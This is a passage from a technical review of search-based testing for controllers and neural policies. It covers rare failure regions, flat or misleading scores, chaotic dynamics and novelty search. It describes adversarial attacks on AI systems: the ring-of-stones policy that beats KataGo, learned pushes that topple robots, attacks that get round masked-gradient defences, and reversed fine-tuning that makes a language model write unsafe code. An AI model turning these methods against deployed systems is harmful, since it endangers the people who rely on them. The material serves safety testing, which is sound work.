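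Most of the landscapes were plateaus. On average, the first fifth of a walk passed before the score changed. Albunian and colleagues traced the flatness to three main causes: yes-or-no flags, code in private methods, which a test can't call directly, and methods that stopped with an error before reaching the branch. These errors happened in 42 percent of calls to methods containing hard branches and 8 percent for easy ones.

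*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) repeated the study on 23 complete web services, which tests can reach only by sending requests from outside. These landscapes were even flatter. The table groups the branches by whether the guided search and the random walk each reached them in at least about half of their runs. "Flat start" is the share of the walk that passed before the score first changed.

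| Branches | Java classes: lag-1 autocorrelation | Java classes: flat start | Web services: lag-1 autocorrelation | Web services: flat start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: both reached them | 0.65 | 11% | 0.76 | 65% |
| Only the guided search reached them | 0.83 | 13% | 0.91 | 92% |
| Hard: neither did | 0.90 | 52% | 0.98 | 98% |

Information content fell in the same order, from 0.40 for easy branches to 0.08 for hard ones in the Java classes, and from 0.10 to 0.005 in the web services. Sahin and colleagues attribute the extra flatness partly to each request touching so little of a web service. In one service with 168 branches, a single test affected between 12 and 90 of them, and the scores of the others stayed at zero.

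The hardest branches had the smoothest landscapes by autocorrelation because a plateau also counts as smooth. Suppose a walk scores 0.5 for its first 600 points and 0.4 for the other 400. Its lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.997, compared with 0.9 for counting ones, although the score changed only once. In the Java classes, autocorrelation had almost no relationship with the guided search's success (a rank correlation of 0.04), and in the web services, higher autocorrelation went with less success (−0.58). Information content predicted success better than autocorrelation in the Java classes (0.49) and about equally well in the web services (0.60).

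These results don't show that jagged landscapes are easy to search. On these programs, a changing score was a good sign because the usual alternative was a plateau. Albunian and colleagues also suspect that many easy branches looked rugged only because their conditions flipped between true and false by chance, in which case the search would have reached them without guidance. In the web services, the random walk reached 116 of the 7,029 branches in at least half of its runs, while the guided search reached them in fewer.

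Both studies calculated density-basin information, a relative of information content that uses pairs of identical labels, but the Java study reported averages of 0.87 to 0.96 and the web-service study 0.002 to 0.043. This disagreement is a reason to treat the measurements themselves with caution. Sahin and colleagues checked their code and asked for the original raw data, but it was no longer available. Under the formula in both papers, a completely flat walk scores 0, so the newer web-service figures fit the plateaus better.

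How far these results carry over to controllers is uncertain. A robustness score is computed from continuous quantities such as distance and pressure, so small changes to the input will often change it slightly. Plateaus may therefore be less common than in code with many yes-or-no flags.

### A steam boiler

The most relevant such measurement for controllers is also by Waeselynck and colleagues, who tested a program that keeps the water level in a simulated steam boiler between two safety limits. If the level leaves that range, the boiler explodes. Each test was a list of equipment faults and when they occurred, such as a steam sensor failing in the third control cycle. The goal of the search was to find lists that either caused an explosion or left the program with incorrect information about the boiler's state.

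Simulated annealing did no better than random sampling at first. In 35 runs of up to 200 tests each, random sampling succeeded 26 times, while simulated annealing succeeded 25 times with one score and 16 with another. The two scores had nearly the same lag-1 autocorrelation (0.52 and 0.53), so this measure did not show which score was worse.

Waeselynck and colleagues then adjusted the constants in the better score to raise the autocorrelation to 0.62. With the new score, simulated annealing succeeded in 33 of 35 runs and used about a third fewer tests in total. This real improvement in searching a hand-designed control program came from changing only the score. It is less clear whether the higher autocorrelation caused the improvement, because the researchers estimated each autocorrelation from ten walks of 100 steps, and individual walks typically differed from the average by 0.13 to 0.17,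 more than the gain of 0.10.

### What a random walk misses

A walk measures only the points it visits. In the 20-bit example, each point on a walk from a random start is equally likely to be any of the million strings, so a 1,000-step walk has at most a 0.1 percent chance of landing on the failure, and thirty such walks have at most a 3 percent chance in total.

If the all-ones string in the trap scored 0, matching its number of zeros, the system would have no failures, but its autocorrelation, neutrality and information content would almost always come out the same. These measures can help explain why a search struggled, but they can't show whether there was a failure to find.

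Weinberger's method also assumes that the statistics of a walk are the same wherever it starts. A small failure region with unusual surroundings breaks this assumption, and nothing in the walk shows that it has. Rodrigues and colleagues used a different kind of walk, which moves at each step to the best of a few random neighbours and so mostly visits the places a guided search would. This helps when the scores lead towards the failures, but in the trap it would take the walk further away from them.

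In the web-service study, for example, the searches reached 9,037 branches, but 2,008 of them never produced the required outcome in any run. Sahin and colleagues excluded these branches because they had too little data on them. Some of these outcomes may be impossible to trigger, but others may just be very hard, and testers would most like to know about those. The published averages therefore describe only targets that at least one search or walk hit.

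Fitness distance correlation has a more basic limit because it requires a known failure to measure distances from, so the tester can't compute it after a search that found none. It can still be useful once another method has found a failure. On the steam condenser, for example, simulated annealing missed violations that a gradient-based search later found. Distances to those violations would show whether the robustness score had been steering simulated annealing away from them.

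### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published these measures for a neural policy and a hand-designed controller on the same system. The boiler study had only a hand-designed program. Rodrigues and colleagues studied neural networks, but they measured the landscape of a search for network designs that recognise images well, not a search for inputs that make a trained network fail. The suggestion that neural policies have more rugged or flatter landscapes is therefore still a guess.

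The experiment would take 30,000 simulations per controller (thirty walks of 1,000 steps), and Song and colleagues allowed up to 36,000 per controller for their searches. Lane keeping would be a good place to start, because their searches found failures in the hand-designed controller and three of the four networks, so a tester could calculate all the measures for both kinds. The tester could not calculate fitness distance correlation for the fourth network, or for the others that survived every search, until someone found a failure.

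## Small and isolated failure regions

A random walk will almost certainly miss a failure region that occupies a millionth of the search space, and so will most random tests. How much this matters depends on how small the failure regions of real controllers are. One reason to expect small regions in neural policies is that training corrects the failures that arise during it, which are mostly the common ones.

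### The odds of missing a failure

If each random test has probability p of hitting a failure, the chance that N independent tests all miss is

(1 − p)^N

A policy that fails on one input in 10,000 has an 86 percent chance of passing all 1,500 random simulations in the ARCH-COMP budget. With the 300 simulations that Song and colleagues allowed, the chance is 97 percent. A tester would need about 30,000 simulations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

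Probabilities this low arise easily when a test has many inputs. Suppose a test has ten numeric inputs, and the system fails only when each is in a particular tenth of its range. The failure region then fills 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, of the input space. At one simulation per second, random testing would take about 300 years on average to hit it. With the twenty segments that ARCH-COMP used for the steam condenser, even a region that spans half of every range would fill only about a millionth of the space.

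The scores around a small failure region may lead the search to it, as they did in the counting-ones example. The region is hard to find when it is also isolated, meaning that nearby scores don't guide the search toward it.

For some networks, engineers can measure the size of the failure region directly. Mazouni and colleagues describe ProVe, a tool that splits the network's input ranges into smaller and smaller boxes until it can determine which boxes break a rule. It then gives the percentage of the input area that causes violations. However, it needs the network's weights, and it checks the network's outputs without simulating the plant.

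### What training leaves behind

Reinforcement learning tends to remove a fault that appears in one training run in ten, because the fault repeatedly lowers the reward. But a fault that appears in one run in 100,000 will turn up about three times in 300,000 runs, which is very little to learn from.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, call this the curse of rarity. They started with a simulated four-legged robot that failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 runs. In three more rounds of training on randomly chosen terrain, the rate never fell below 3.57. They then trained a small network to predict which terrain was risky and used it to choose the training data, which lowered the rate to 2.48 after three rounds. The choice of data may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions used different training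 settings and the guided one kept the original policy for low-risk situations. On a robot-arm benchmark, random training alone cut the failure rate from 5.84 to 3.27 percent. This is consistent with random training working only while failures are common, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

Adversarial training is meant to address this by searching for failures and training the network on them, but it can remove only the failures that the search can reach. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, using another simulated four-legged robot. They trained a second network, the adversary, to knock the robot over, but allowed it to push sideways in only one direction. After they had trained the robot to withstand these pushes, a new adversary that could push in both directions knocked it over again, mostly by pushing in the direction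 the first adversary could not use.

The failures that remain are those that were too rare to matter during training or that the developers' search could not reach. If a tester later runs a similar search and finds nothing, that is weak evidence of safety, because training has already removed the failures such a search finds.

Hand-designed controllers don't automatically go through such a process. Their failures will often lie at the edges of their operating range or where the engineer's assumptions stop holding. For example, the linear model in the cruise-control benchmark is probably least accurate when the cars accelerate or brake hard. A tester can guess this and try the extremes first. This is only a tendency, though, because engineers also tune controllers on test runs, which hides common failures much as training does.

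### Learning from weaker versions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling and tested it from random starting postures. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it on another 300,000 random episodes would have about a 6.5 percent chance of finding no failures. Of the 50 versions they compared, 36 never fell under random testing, so the tests could not show which of the 36 was safest.

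They solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often. They trained a network to predict how likely the agent was to fall, given its starting posture and the stage of training. To test the final agent, they drew a large batch of starting postures, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until the agent fell.

| Test | Random testing | With the predictor |
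|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: episodes to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Simulated driving: episodes to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: expected search time | 77 hours | 6 minutes, plus 70 to train the predictor |

These are medians over five agents. The predictor provided information about where the failure region was, which an episode's yes-or-no result could not. It did not make the region any larger.

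They also tried replaying the starting postures from which the agent had fallen during training. In the median case, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, so those postures were still more dangerous than average. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all the replayed postures, although random testing showed that it still fell from others.

The predictor works only if the final agent's failures are related to those of earlier versions. This seems to have been true of the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often the agent fell, and checked the estimates against 20 million random episodes. With the predictor, they needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. If the predictor had overlooked a large share of the failures, the estimates would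 have been much less reliable.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The failures it studies come from the model's random word choices on a given prompt, so a tester can run the same prompt thousands of times and see none. In the paper's main example, a model fine-tuned to write code that compares passwords safely typically produces no unsafe comparisons in 2,000 runs.

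To make the failure common, they reverse the effect of the fine-tuning. If p₀ is the original model's probability for the next token (a word or part of one) and p₁ is the fine-tuned model's, they sample from a new distribution:

log p = log p₀ + α·(log p₀ − log p₁) + constant

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and positive values go past the original in the unsafe direction. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. The logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly linearly with α over a range of values, so researchers can measure the rate where failures are common and extrapolate to where failures are rare. Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

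Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by changing a model's weights to make a rare event more likely, then correcting for the change. In their comparison, a rival method that makes local changes to one output at a time never found events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000. They attribute this to its difficulty in finding isolated clusters of outputs. The events were chosen to be easy to verify, such as whether a particular token appears, so the result may not carry over to failures such as an agent deleting a database.

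Rare failures can also cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that the remaining errors of language models on nearly solved benchmarks are concentrated in certain regions of the test space, and it directs its sampling towards those regions. Finding one such failure makes others easier to find.

### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that self-play should already have found the easy ways to beat KataGo and taught it to resist them.

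Researchers trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or gradients. It started against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved. It learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too soon, as long as KataGo didn't look ahead, and its training took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than any human.

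Amateur players can beat this adversary, so it wasn't simply better at Go than KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo had been public for about three years, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the weakness before. Ordinary games almost never lead to these positions, but an opponent who knew about the weakness could bring about the failure almost at will.

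KataGo's developer began including ring positions in the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table includes the hand-written rule for comparison. The figures in brackets are the number of positions KataGo examined per move, where known.

| Defence | Games won by an earlier attack | Games won by a new or retrained attack |
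|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule against passing early | 0 of 1,000 | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 0 of 50 (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few percent | 81% (512) |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Each defence worked against the attack the developers already had but lost to an attack trained specifically against it. Most of the effective new attacks were variants of the ring. To a human, the variants look nearly the same and are equally easy to counter, but the networks had learned to handle the versions they had trained on and not similar ones. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents another design, which mixes two kinds of network. Tseng and colleagues describe this design as more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

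Whether the surviving failures were harder to find depended on how many positions KataGo examined per move. After the nine rounds of retraining, a fresh adversary needed less computing power to start beating the program at 256 positions per move than the original adversary had needed against the undefended version. At 4,096 positions, however, the fresh adversary's win rate levelled off at 4 percent. Another adversary, trained further from the previous rounds, won 42 percent of games at 65,536 positions, so the 4 percent figure understated how vulnerable the program was. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

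Three of the intermediate versions also looked unusually robust, because the adversaries trained against them won relatively few games. The last adversary, which trained for longer, could beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these versions were no safer than the final one and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in local minima. This is direct evidence that a search can make a neural policy look safer than it is.

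The Go results also show a limit of learning from weaker versions. Starting against weak versions of KataGo helped the adversary learn, but its early attacks did not transfer well to the final version. Different versions had different weaknesses, so a predictor trained only on old failures could have missed the weakness involving rings of stones.

### Legged robots

Shi and colleagues also compared their learned adversary with standard push tests. A simulated four-legged robot walked forward on flat ground while the tester pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. The standard tests used constant pushes, pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-force pushes in random directions, and short impacts. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

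They then invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the robot with joysticks for five minutes each. The volunteers could also change its steering commands. Three volunteers made the robot fall, after 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary with similar restrictions took 1.4 seconds.

A more advanced policy, used in the winning entry to an underground robotics competition, had a different kind of weakness. The adversary could alter the robot's movement commands, add errors of up to 3 degrees to its sense of orientation, or apply small forces to its feet. Within the allowed limits, no single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did, so testing them one at a time would have revealed no failures. The attack also made the real robot fall. Orientation errors of this size are realistic, since the real robot's errors reach nearly 3 degrees in ordinary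 indoor walking.

After further training that included these attacks, a new adversary could not make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot also coped better with wet surfaces and rough ground outdoors, so some of the improvement was real. But given what happened with KataGo, one failed attempt to train a new adversary is limited evidence that no failures remain. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended policies against 432 versions of a learned attacker, each with different settings, and found that the strongest 5 percent against one policy overlapped little with those against another. An attacker tuned on one controller may therefore be a poor test of the next.

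In *Keep on Going* (2025), which covers humanoid robots, the adversary also learns when to attack, so that it can do the most damage with the fewest disturbances.

Shi and colleagues also attacked a model predictive controller for a different four-legged robot, with the same limits on commands and orientation errors, and made it fall in simulation. A hand-designed controller can therefore fail under small disturbances well inside its normal range. They did not report how the controller fared under random tests or how much training the adversary needed, so the result can't show which kind of controller has failures that are harder to find. The earlier results also don't show that legged robots would be easier to test if engineers wrote their controllers by hand.

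### When failures are close to every input

Adversarial examples, the best-known failures of neural networks, are not rare in this sense. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, with a slight change that makes the network give a badly wrong answer. For an image classifier without special defences, such changes exist for almost any image, and a search that uses the network's gradients usually finds one within a few steps.

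A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of n inputs, all with weights of the same size w, and the tester may change each input by at most ε. The gradient gives the sign of each weight, so the tester can make every change push the output in the same direction, moving it by ε·w·n in total. If the tester picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total is typically about ε·w·√n. Knowing the gradient therefore multiplies the effect by about √n. That factor is about 3 for ten inputs and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values. Real networks aren't linear, but over very small changes they are often close enough to linear for the argument to work.

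Every input can have failures close to it, even when those failures fill only a tiny share of the surrounding space. Random noise rarely hits them, but a gradient-based search goes almost directly to one. How hard a failure region is to find therefore depends on its size, which inputs the search may vary, and what information it can use.

The studies differ in what the tester could change and how it searched. Uesato and colleagues let the tester choose only the humanoid's starting posture, from the distribution used in training. If the tester could also have added small errors to the humanoid's sensor readings at every step, falls would probably have been much easier to cause. The adversary that made the real four-legged robot fall could set three commands and three orientation errors 50 times a second. Yaghoubi and Fainekos varied the same steam flow in all their searches on the steam condenser,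 but only the searches that used gradients succeeded.

The searches in Song and colleagues' benchmark used neither gradients nor sensor readings. They varied a few input signals from outside the loop and had only the score of each run to guide them, so a small failure region in one of the networks could have been hard for them to find, even if a search with gradients or sensor readings would have found a failure quickly.

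## Scores that are flat, jagged or misleading

A small failure region is harder to find if the scores around it are flat, jagged or misleading. All three problems occur in tests of hand-written software. It is less clear whether neural policies make them worse, partly because some of the best measurements come from training networks rather than testing them.

### One quantity can hide another

The score of two conditions joined by "and" is the lower of their margins, so one quantity can mask the other when their sizes are very different, as with road speed and engine speed. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*.

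Suppose a car must always stay below 135 km/h and below 4,780 revolutions per minute (rpm), and a search has tried three runs:

| Run | Top speed | Top rpm | Speed margin | Engine margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4,750 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 104 | 4,750 | 31 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 80 | 4,760 | 55 | 20 | 20 |

The search gives A and B the same score, although B came much closer to breaking the speed limit. It ranks C highest, although C was the slowest of the three, so its next inputs will probably push the engine harder without making the car go faster.

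Zhang (2020), in *Hierarchical Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification*, tested this requirement on a simulated automatic transmission whose engine never exceeds 4,780 rpm. The car can break only the speed limit, but the engine can easily get close to its own limit, so the engine margin is often the lower one. Zhang then changed the unit of speed by multiplying the signal and its limit by the same factor, which doesn't affect the car or its failures. The table shows how many of 150 searches found a violation (30 for each of five speed limits, from 133 to 137 km/h).

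| Speed multiplied by | Ordinary robustness score | Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 148 | 147 |
| 1 | 56 | 140 |
| 10 | 2 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 140 |

Multiplying speed by ten to bring the two quantities closer in size makes failures harder to find here, because it enlarges the speed margin and only the lower margin counts. With speed scaled this way, 148 of 150 searches found nothing wrong with a car that breaks the speed limit.

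Zhang's method avoids comparing the margins. It treats the two conditions like slot machines in a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which machine pays best by playing them. For each test, the method picks one condition and tries to lower that margin alone. The payoff is the fraction by which the search has lowered the margin so far:

gain = (highest margin so far − latest margin) / highest margin so far

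Cutting the speed margin from 60 to 15 gives a gain of 0.75, and cutting the engine margin from 40 to 30 gives a gain of 0.25. The units cancel, so the choice of speed unit no longer affects the comparison. The method usually picks the condition with the larger gain, but it adds a bonus for rarely tried conditions so that a few unlucky tests don't rule one out.

ForeSee, a tool that Khandait and colleagues describe in their competition report, changes the score itself. Its QB-robustness combines a quantitative margin for one condition with a Boolean (true-or-false) check of the others. If ForeSee picks speed for the margin in the example above, the three runs score 45, 31 and 55, and the search correctly ranks B first. A run that broke the engine limit would still count as a violation, so the change affects only how the search is guided.

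A long requirement with many nested conditions gives the search many margins it could try to lower, and some guide it better than others. ForeSee uses a tree search to try different margins and CMA-ES to lower the one it has selected. Tests spent on an unhelpful margin leave fewer tests for the others.

Masking comes from the way the requirement combines its conditions, so replacing a hand-designed controller with a network neither creates nor removes it. A network could still change how much masking matters, for example by running the engine closer to its limit than a hand-written rule would. One of Zhang's three test systems had a neural controller, which holds a magnet at a set height above an electromagnet. For that system, the bandit method raised the average number of successful searches from 20.8 to 22.6 out of 30 on one group of requirements and from 27.2 to 30 on another, compared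 with a rise from 14.1 to 28.2 on the speed-and-rpm requirement. The smaller gains suggest that masking was a minor problem for this one network.

### When the score does not move

Conditions joined by "or" can produce a plateau, because the score is the higher of the two margins. Another of Zhang's requirements is that the car must go faster than 35 km/h whenever it is in fourth gear, which means that at every moment either the gear is not 4 or the speed is above 35 km/h. In third gear at 30 km/h, the gear is 1 away from 4 and the speed margin is −5, so the score at that moment is 1. At 10 km/h in the same gear, the speed margin is −25, but the score is still 1.

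Once a run includes such a moment, its score can fall below 1 only if the car is in fourth gear at less than 36 km/h, and by then it has almost violated the requirement. Zhang shows two runs from the same search that both score exactly 1, although their throttle, brake and speed curves differ. The bandit method avoids this problem by measuring the speed margin only while the car is in fourth gear. Across five versions of the requirement, that raised the average number of successful searches from 20.2 to 29.4 out of 30.

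ARCH-COMP has requirements with even less to measure. Four of them require only that the transmission stay in a particular gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. One competing tool, ATheNA, lets an engineer write an additional score by hand and choose how much weight the robustness score gets. For the requirements about first and fourth gear, the ATheNA team gave robustness a weight of zero. Their replacement score for first gear steered the first three throttle settings towards 35, 0 and 50 percent.

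The ATheNA team designed these scores by reverse-engineering the models. That is practical when someone can read the gear-shifting logic, but a neural policy has no readable rule that someone could use to work out a throttle pattern. Flat scores may therefore be harder to fix for neural policies, even if they are no more common. I infer this from how the tools work and know of no experiment that measures it.

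Tests of trained policies often record only whether the policy failed, so the search can't tell which passing runs came closer to failure. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues instead score each run by the total reward the policy earned and search for inputs that lower it. Neural policies trained by reinforcement learning have an advantage here, because the tester can reuse the reward function from training. Reward is an imperfect guide to failure, though, because a robot that walks slowly and safely may earn less than one that nearly falls over.

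A controller can also flatten the score by reaching the limit of what it can command, which engineers call saturation. If the brake is already fully on, a slightly more alarming sensor reading doesn't change the command. Hand-designed controllers often cap the command explicitly, while many networks pass their output through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.00018 at an input of 5, so a search that follows gradients to alter sensor readings gets a signal more than 5,000 times weaker.

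If the tester controls the lead car and not the sensors, the score still depends on what the lead car does, even when the controller is saturated. But the controller is no longer correcting for the lead car's behavior, so small differences between runs can grow.

### Small changes that grow

Suppose the error in a control loop would grow by 10 percent per step if nothing corrected it, and the command u reduces it:

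next error = 1.1·e − u

With the rule u = 0.3·e, the next error is 0.8·e, so two runs that start slightly apart converge. If the command is stuck at its limit, u is the same in both runs, and the difference between them grows by 10 percent per step. After 50 steps, the difference is 117 times as large. The same happens with a capped PID controller and a saturated network.

Over continuous time, a small initial difference δ becomes roughly

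δ·e^(λT)

after T seconds. The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which is negative if nearby runs converge and positive if they separate. With λ = 0.5 per second and T = 20 seconds, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A difference of a tenth of a millimetre becomes 2.2 metres. (The growth stops once the runs are as far apart as the system allows.)

This limits how far ahead a score can guide a search. If the search changes an input by 1 percent of its range and λ is 0.5, the two runs are unrelated after about 9 seconds, because the difference between them has grown by a factor of e^(0.5 × 9.2), or about 100. Making the change 100 times smaller delays this by only another 9 seconds. If the requirement concerns what happens at second 30, neighbouring inputs can have unrelated scores, and guided search does little better than random testing.

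Some trained policies produce loops like this. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured Lyapunov exponents for policies trained with SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3, using three separately trained policies per method on each task. All three methods produced chaotic motion when a simulated two-legged walker had to stand, walk or run, and when a simulated cheetah had to run. Runs that started 0.0001 units apart separated widely. When the controller did nothing, the largest exponent was zero, so the physics alone did not amplify the difference.

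That result was measured on neural policies, but it doesn't compare them with hand-designed controllers. A robot with no controller lies still, whereas any controller that makes it run has to deal with repeated impacts between its feet and the ground. A hand-written running controller might therefore be chaotic too.

Chaotic motion doesn't always make the score jagged. Two runs of a walking robot can have completely different joint positions after ten seconds, yet the lowest height the body reaches can be nearly the same in both, so they would score similarly on a requirement that the robot must not fall. A tester would have to measure the score's autocorrelation for that requirement to find out how much the chaos affects it.

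### Fractal landscapes

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, worked out what this growth can do to the total reward during training. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ slightly below 1. Suppose two policies differ by a small amount δ. Their runs stay similar for about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. Rewards after that point make up roughly this share of the total:

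γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^(−ln γ/λ)

This is a rough estimate of how much the two total rewards can differ. If γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.1 per step, the exponent −ln γ/λ is about 0.1. Making the policy change 1,000 times smaller then only halves the possible difference in reward, whereas on a smooth landscape the difference would shrink about 1,000-fold. The landscape can therefore be fractal, with more jaggedness appearing at every finer scale. If λ is below −ln γ, which is about 0.01 here, discounting outweighs the growth and the landscape stays smooth.

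The result concerns the training landscape, where the search changes the policy, whereas falsification keeps the policy fixed and changes the input. The same calculation works for a small change to the starting state, so a fractal testing landscape is plausible for a chaotic policy. A robustness score might be affected even more, because it doesn't discount late events. But these are inferences, and they apply to any controller that makes nearby runs diverge.

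### Jumps in hand-written rules

Hand-designed controllers can make scores jagged too, because engineers often write separate rules for separate situations. In ARCH-COMP's fuel-control problem, the controller works in a normal mode at throttle angles below 61.2 degrees and in a power mode above that. The collision-avoidance system for a fighter aircraft uses a finite-state machine, which switches between manoeuvres when quantities cross set thresholds. A tiny change in the input can move a run across a threshold and change everything that happens afterwards.

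Rounding an input near a mode boundary can make a valid test invalid. Khandait and colleagues report that their checker rejected some fuel-control inputs from one tool because the throttle was exactly 61.2 degrees, which that requirement did not allow. The original inputs were just below the limit, but the file format rounded them up.

A network that outputs a continuous command has no such jumps, although its output can change steeply. Jumps do occur when a network chooses between a few actions. For example, the spacecraft policy that Mazouni and colleagues tested has four options, such as firing the main engine or doing nothing, and a slight change in what it observes can switch it from one to another. Replacing hand-written rules with a network therefore may not make the landscape more rugged, and for some systems it may make it smoother.

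Some tools allow for jumps in the score. Part-X divides the input space into regions and fits a separate statistical model in each, so it needs the score to be continuous only locally. CRLFal, the tool that trains a network to produce inputs, gives that network feedback after each part of the run by estimating how much the current behaviour is contributing to a violation. This should be especially useful where differences grow quickly, because the early feedback arrives before they become large, but the competition did not test that explanation.

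### Near misses that lead nowhere

A run with a low score came close to violating the requirement, but its input may not be close to any input that causes a violation. Suppose a car's emergency brake works so well when another car cuts in sharply that these cut-ins produce many near misses but no crashes. The car's sensors also lose track of motorcycles on tight bends, where runs score high unless the car hits one. A search guided by the score would use its test budget on cut-ins rather than tight bends.

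Training could make this pattern more common in neural policies. If the reward penalises small gaps, the network gets a lot of practice at handling them, and the remaining failures may be ones that come with little warning. This is plausible, but a tester would have to measure the fitness distance correlation around known failures to establish it.

The best evidence that a search can mislead when run against a neural policy comes from retrained versions of KataGo that looked robust only because the searches against them had got stuck. This evidence doesn't show whether searches against a hand-written Go program would have got stuck too.

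### Masked gradients

Some defences against adversarial examples make the gradient useless without removing the failures. For example, if a network rounds each sensor reading to the nearest 0.1 before using it, a very small change to the reading usually has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a search that follows it doesn't move. Larger changes can still make the network fail.

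Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly.

Their attacks replaced the useless gradient with a usable one. If a defence uses rounding, for example, the attacker runs the network unchanged but computes the gradient as though the rounding step were absent. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which cancels most of the noise.

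They also listed signs that a defence is masking its gradients. One is that an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds more often than one that does. Gradients are extra information, so using them should not make an attack worse. Another is that random sampling finds failures close to an input where the gradient-based attack found none. A tester can make the same checks on a control policy.

The evidence on masking here comes from image classifiers and doesn't show how often masking occurs in control policies. Masking can also occur in hand-designed controllers, since one that rounds its sensor readings has zero gradients. Masking in the strict sense can't explain why Song and colleagues found no failures in 12 networks, because their searches didn't use gradients. However, rounding can create plateaus even for a search without gradients if it takes very small steps.

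### Rewarding new behaviour

If the score leads away from the failures, a search can do better by partly ignoring it. Novelty search rewards an input for producing behaviour unlike anything the search has seen. The tester describes each run by a few features, such as where a robot ended up, and calculates its average distance from the k most similar earlier runs:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

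Feldmeier and Fraser (2024), in *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty*, added novelty search to a tool that tests computer games by training small networks to play them. In one game, the player has to reach a portal on the other side of a wall. The ordinary score is the distance to the portal, so it penalises the detour around the wall. In the other, the player has to navigate a series of menus, and the score often gives no guidance because the program compares menu names, and a name is either right or wrong.

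The modified tool used novelty only to break ties between players with the same score. In ten-hour searches, the ordinary tool got past the wall in 7 of 10 attempts and the version with novelty in all 10. With novelty, the tests reached 82.7 percent of the program's code in the wall game, up from 79.5 percent, and 48.0 percent in the menu game, up from 45.8 percent. These are modest gains on two games chosen because novelty seemed likely to help. Both games are ordinary hand-written programs, so a score can be misleading even when the target isn't a neural policy.

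Quality-diversity search still scores every candidate but compares it only with candidates that behave similarly. Its best-known version, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and stores the best-scoring example in each. A player that has moved away from the portal competes only with others that ended up in the same area, so the search can keep it long enough to use it as the starting point for a route around the wall.

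*Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity* (Feiden and Garcke, 2023) compared several methods on 100 mazes. Each method searched for the weights of a small network that would steer an agent to the exit. An agent that didn't reach it received a reward based on its straight-line distance from the exit, so the search could get stuck on networks that steered the agent into any dead end near the exit.

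| Method | Final network solved the maze | Search found a solution at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 16.3% | 18.3% |
| Evolution strategy, reward only | 17.7% | 60% |
| Evolution strategy, novelty only | 19.7% | 64.2% |
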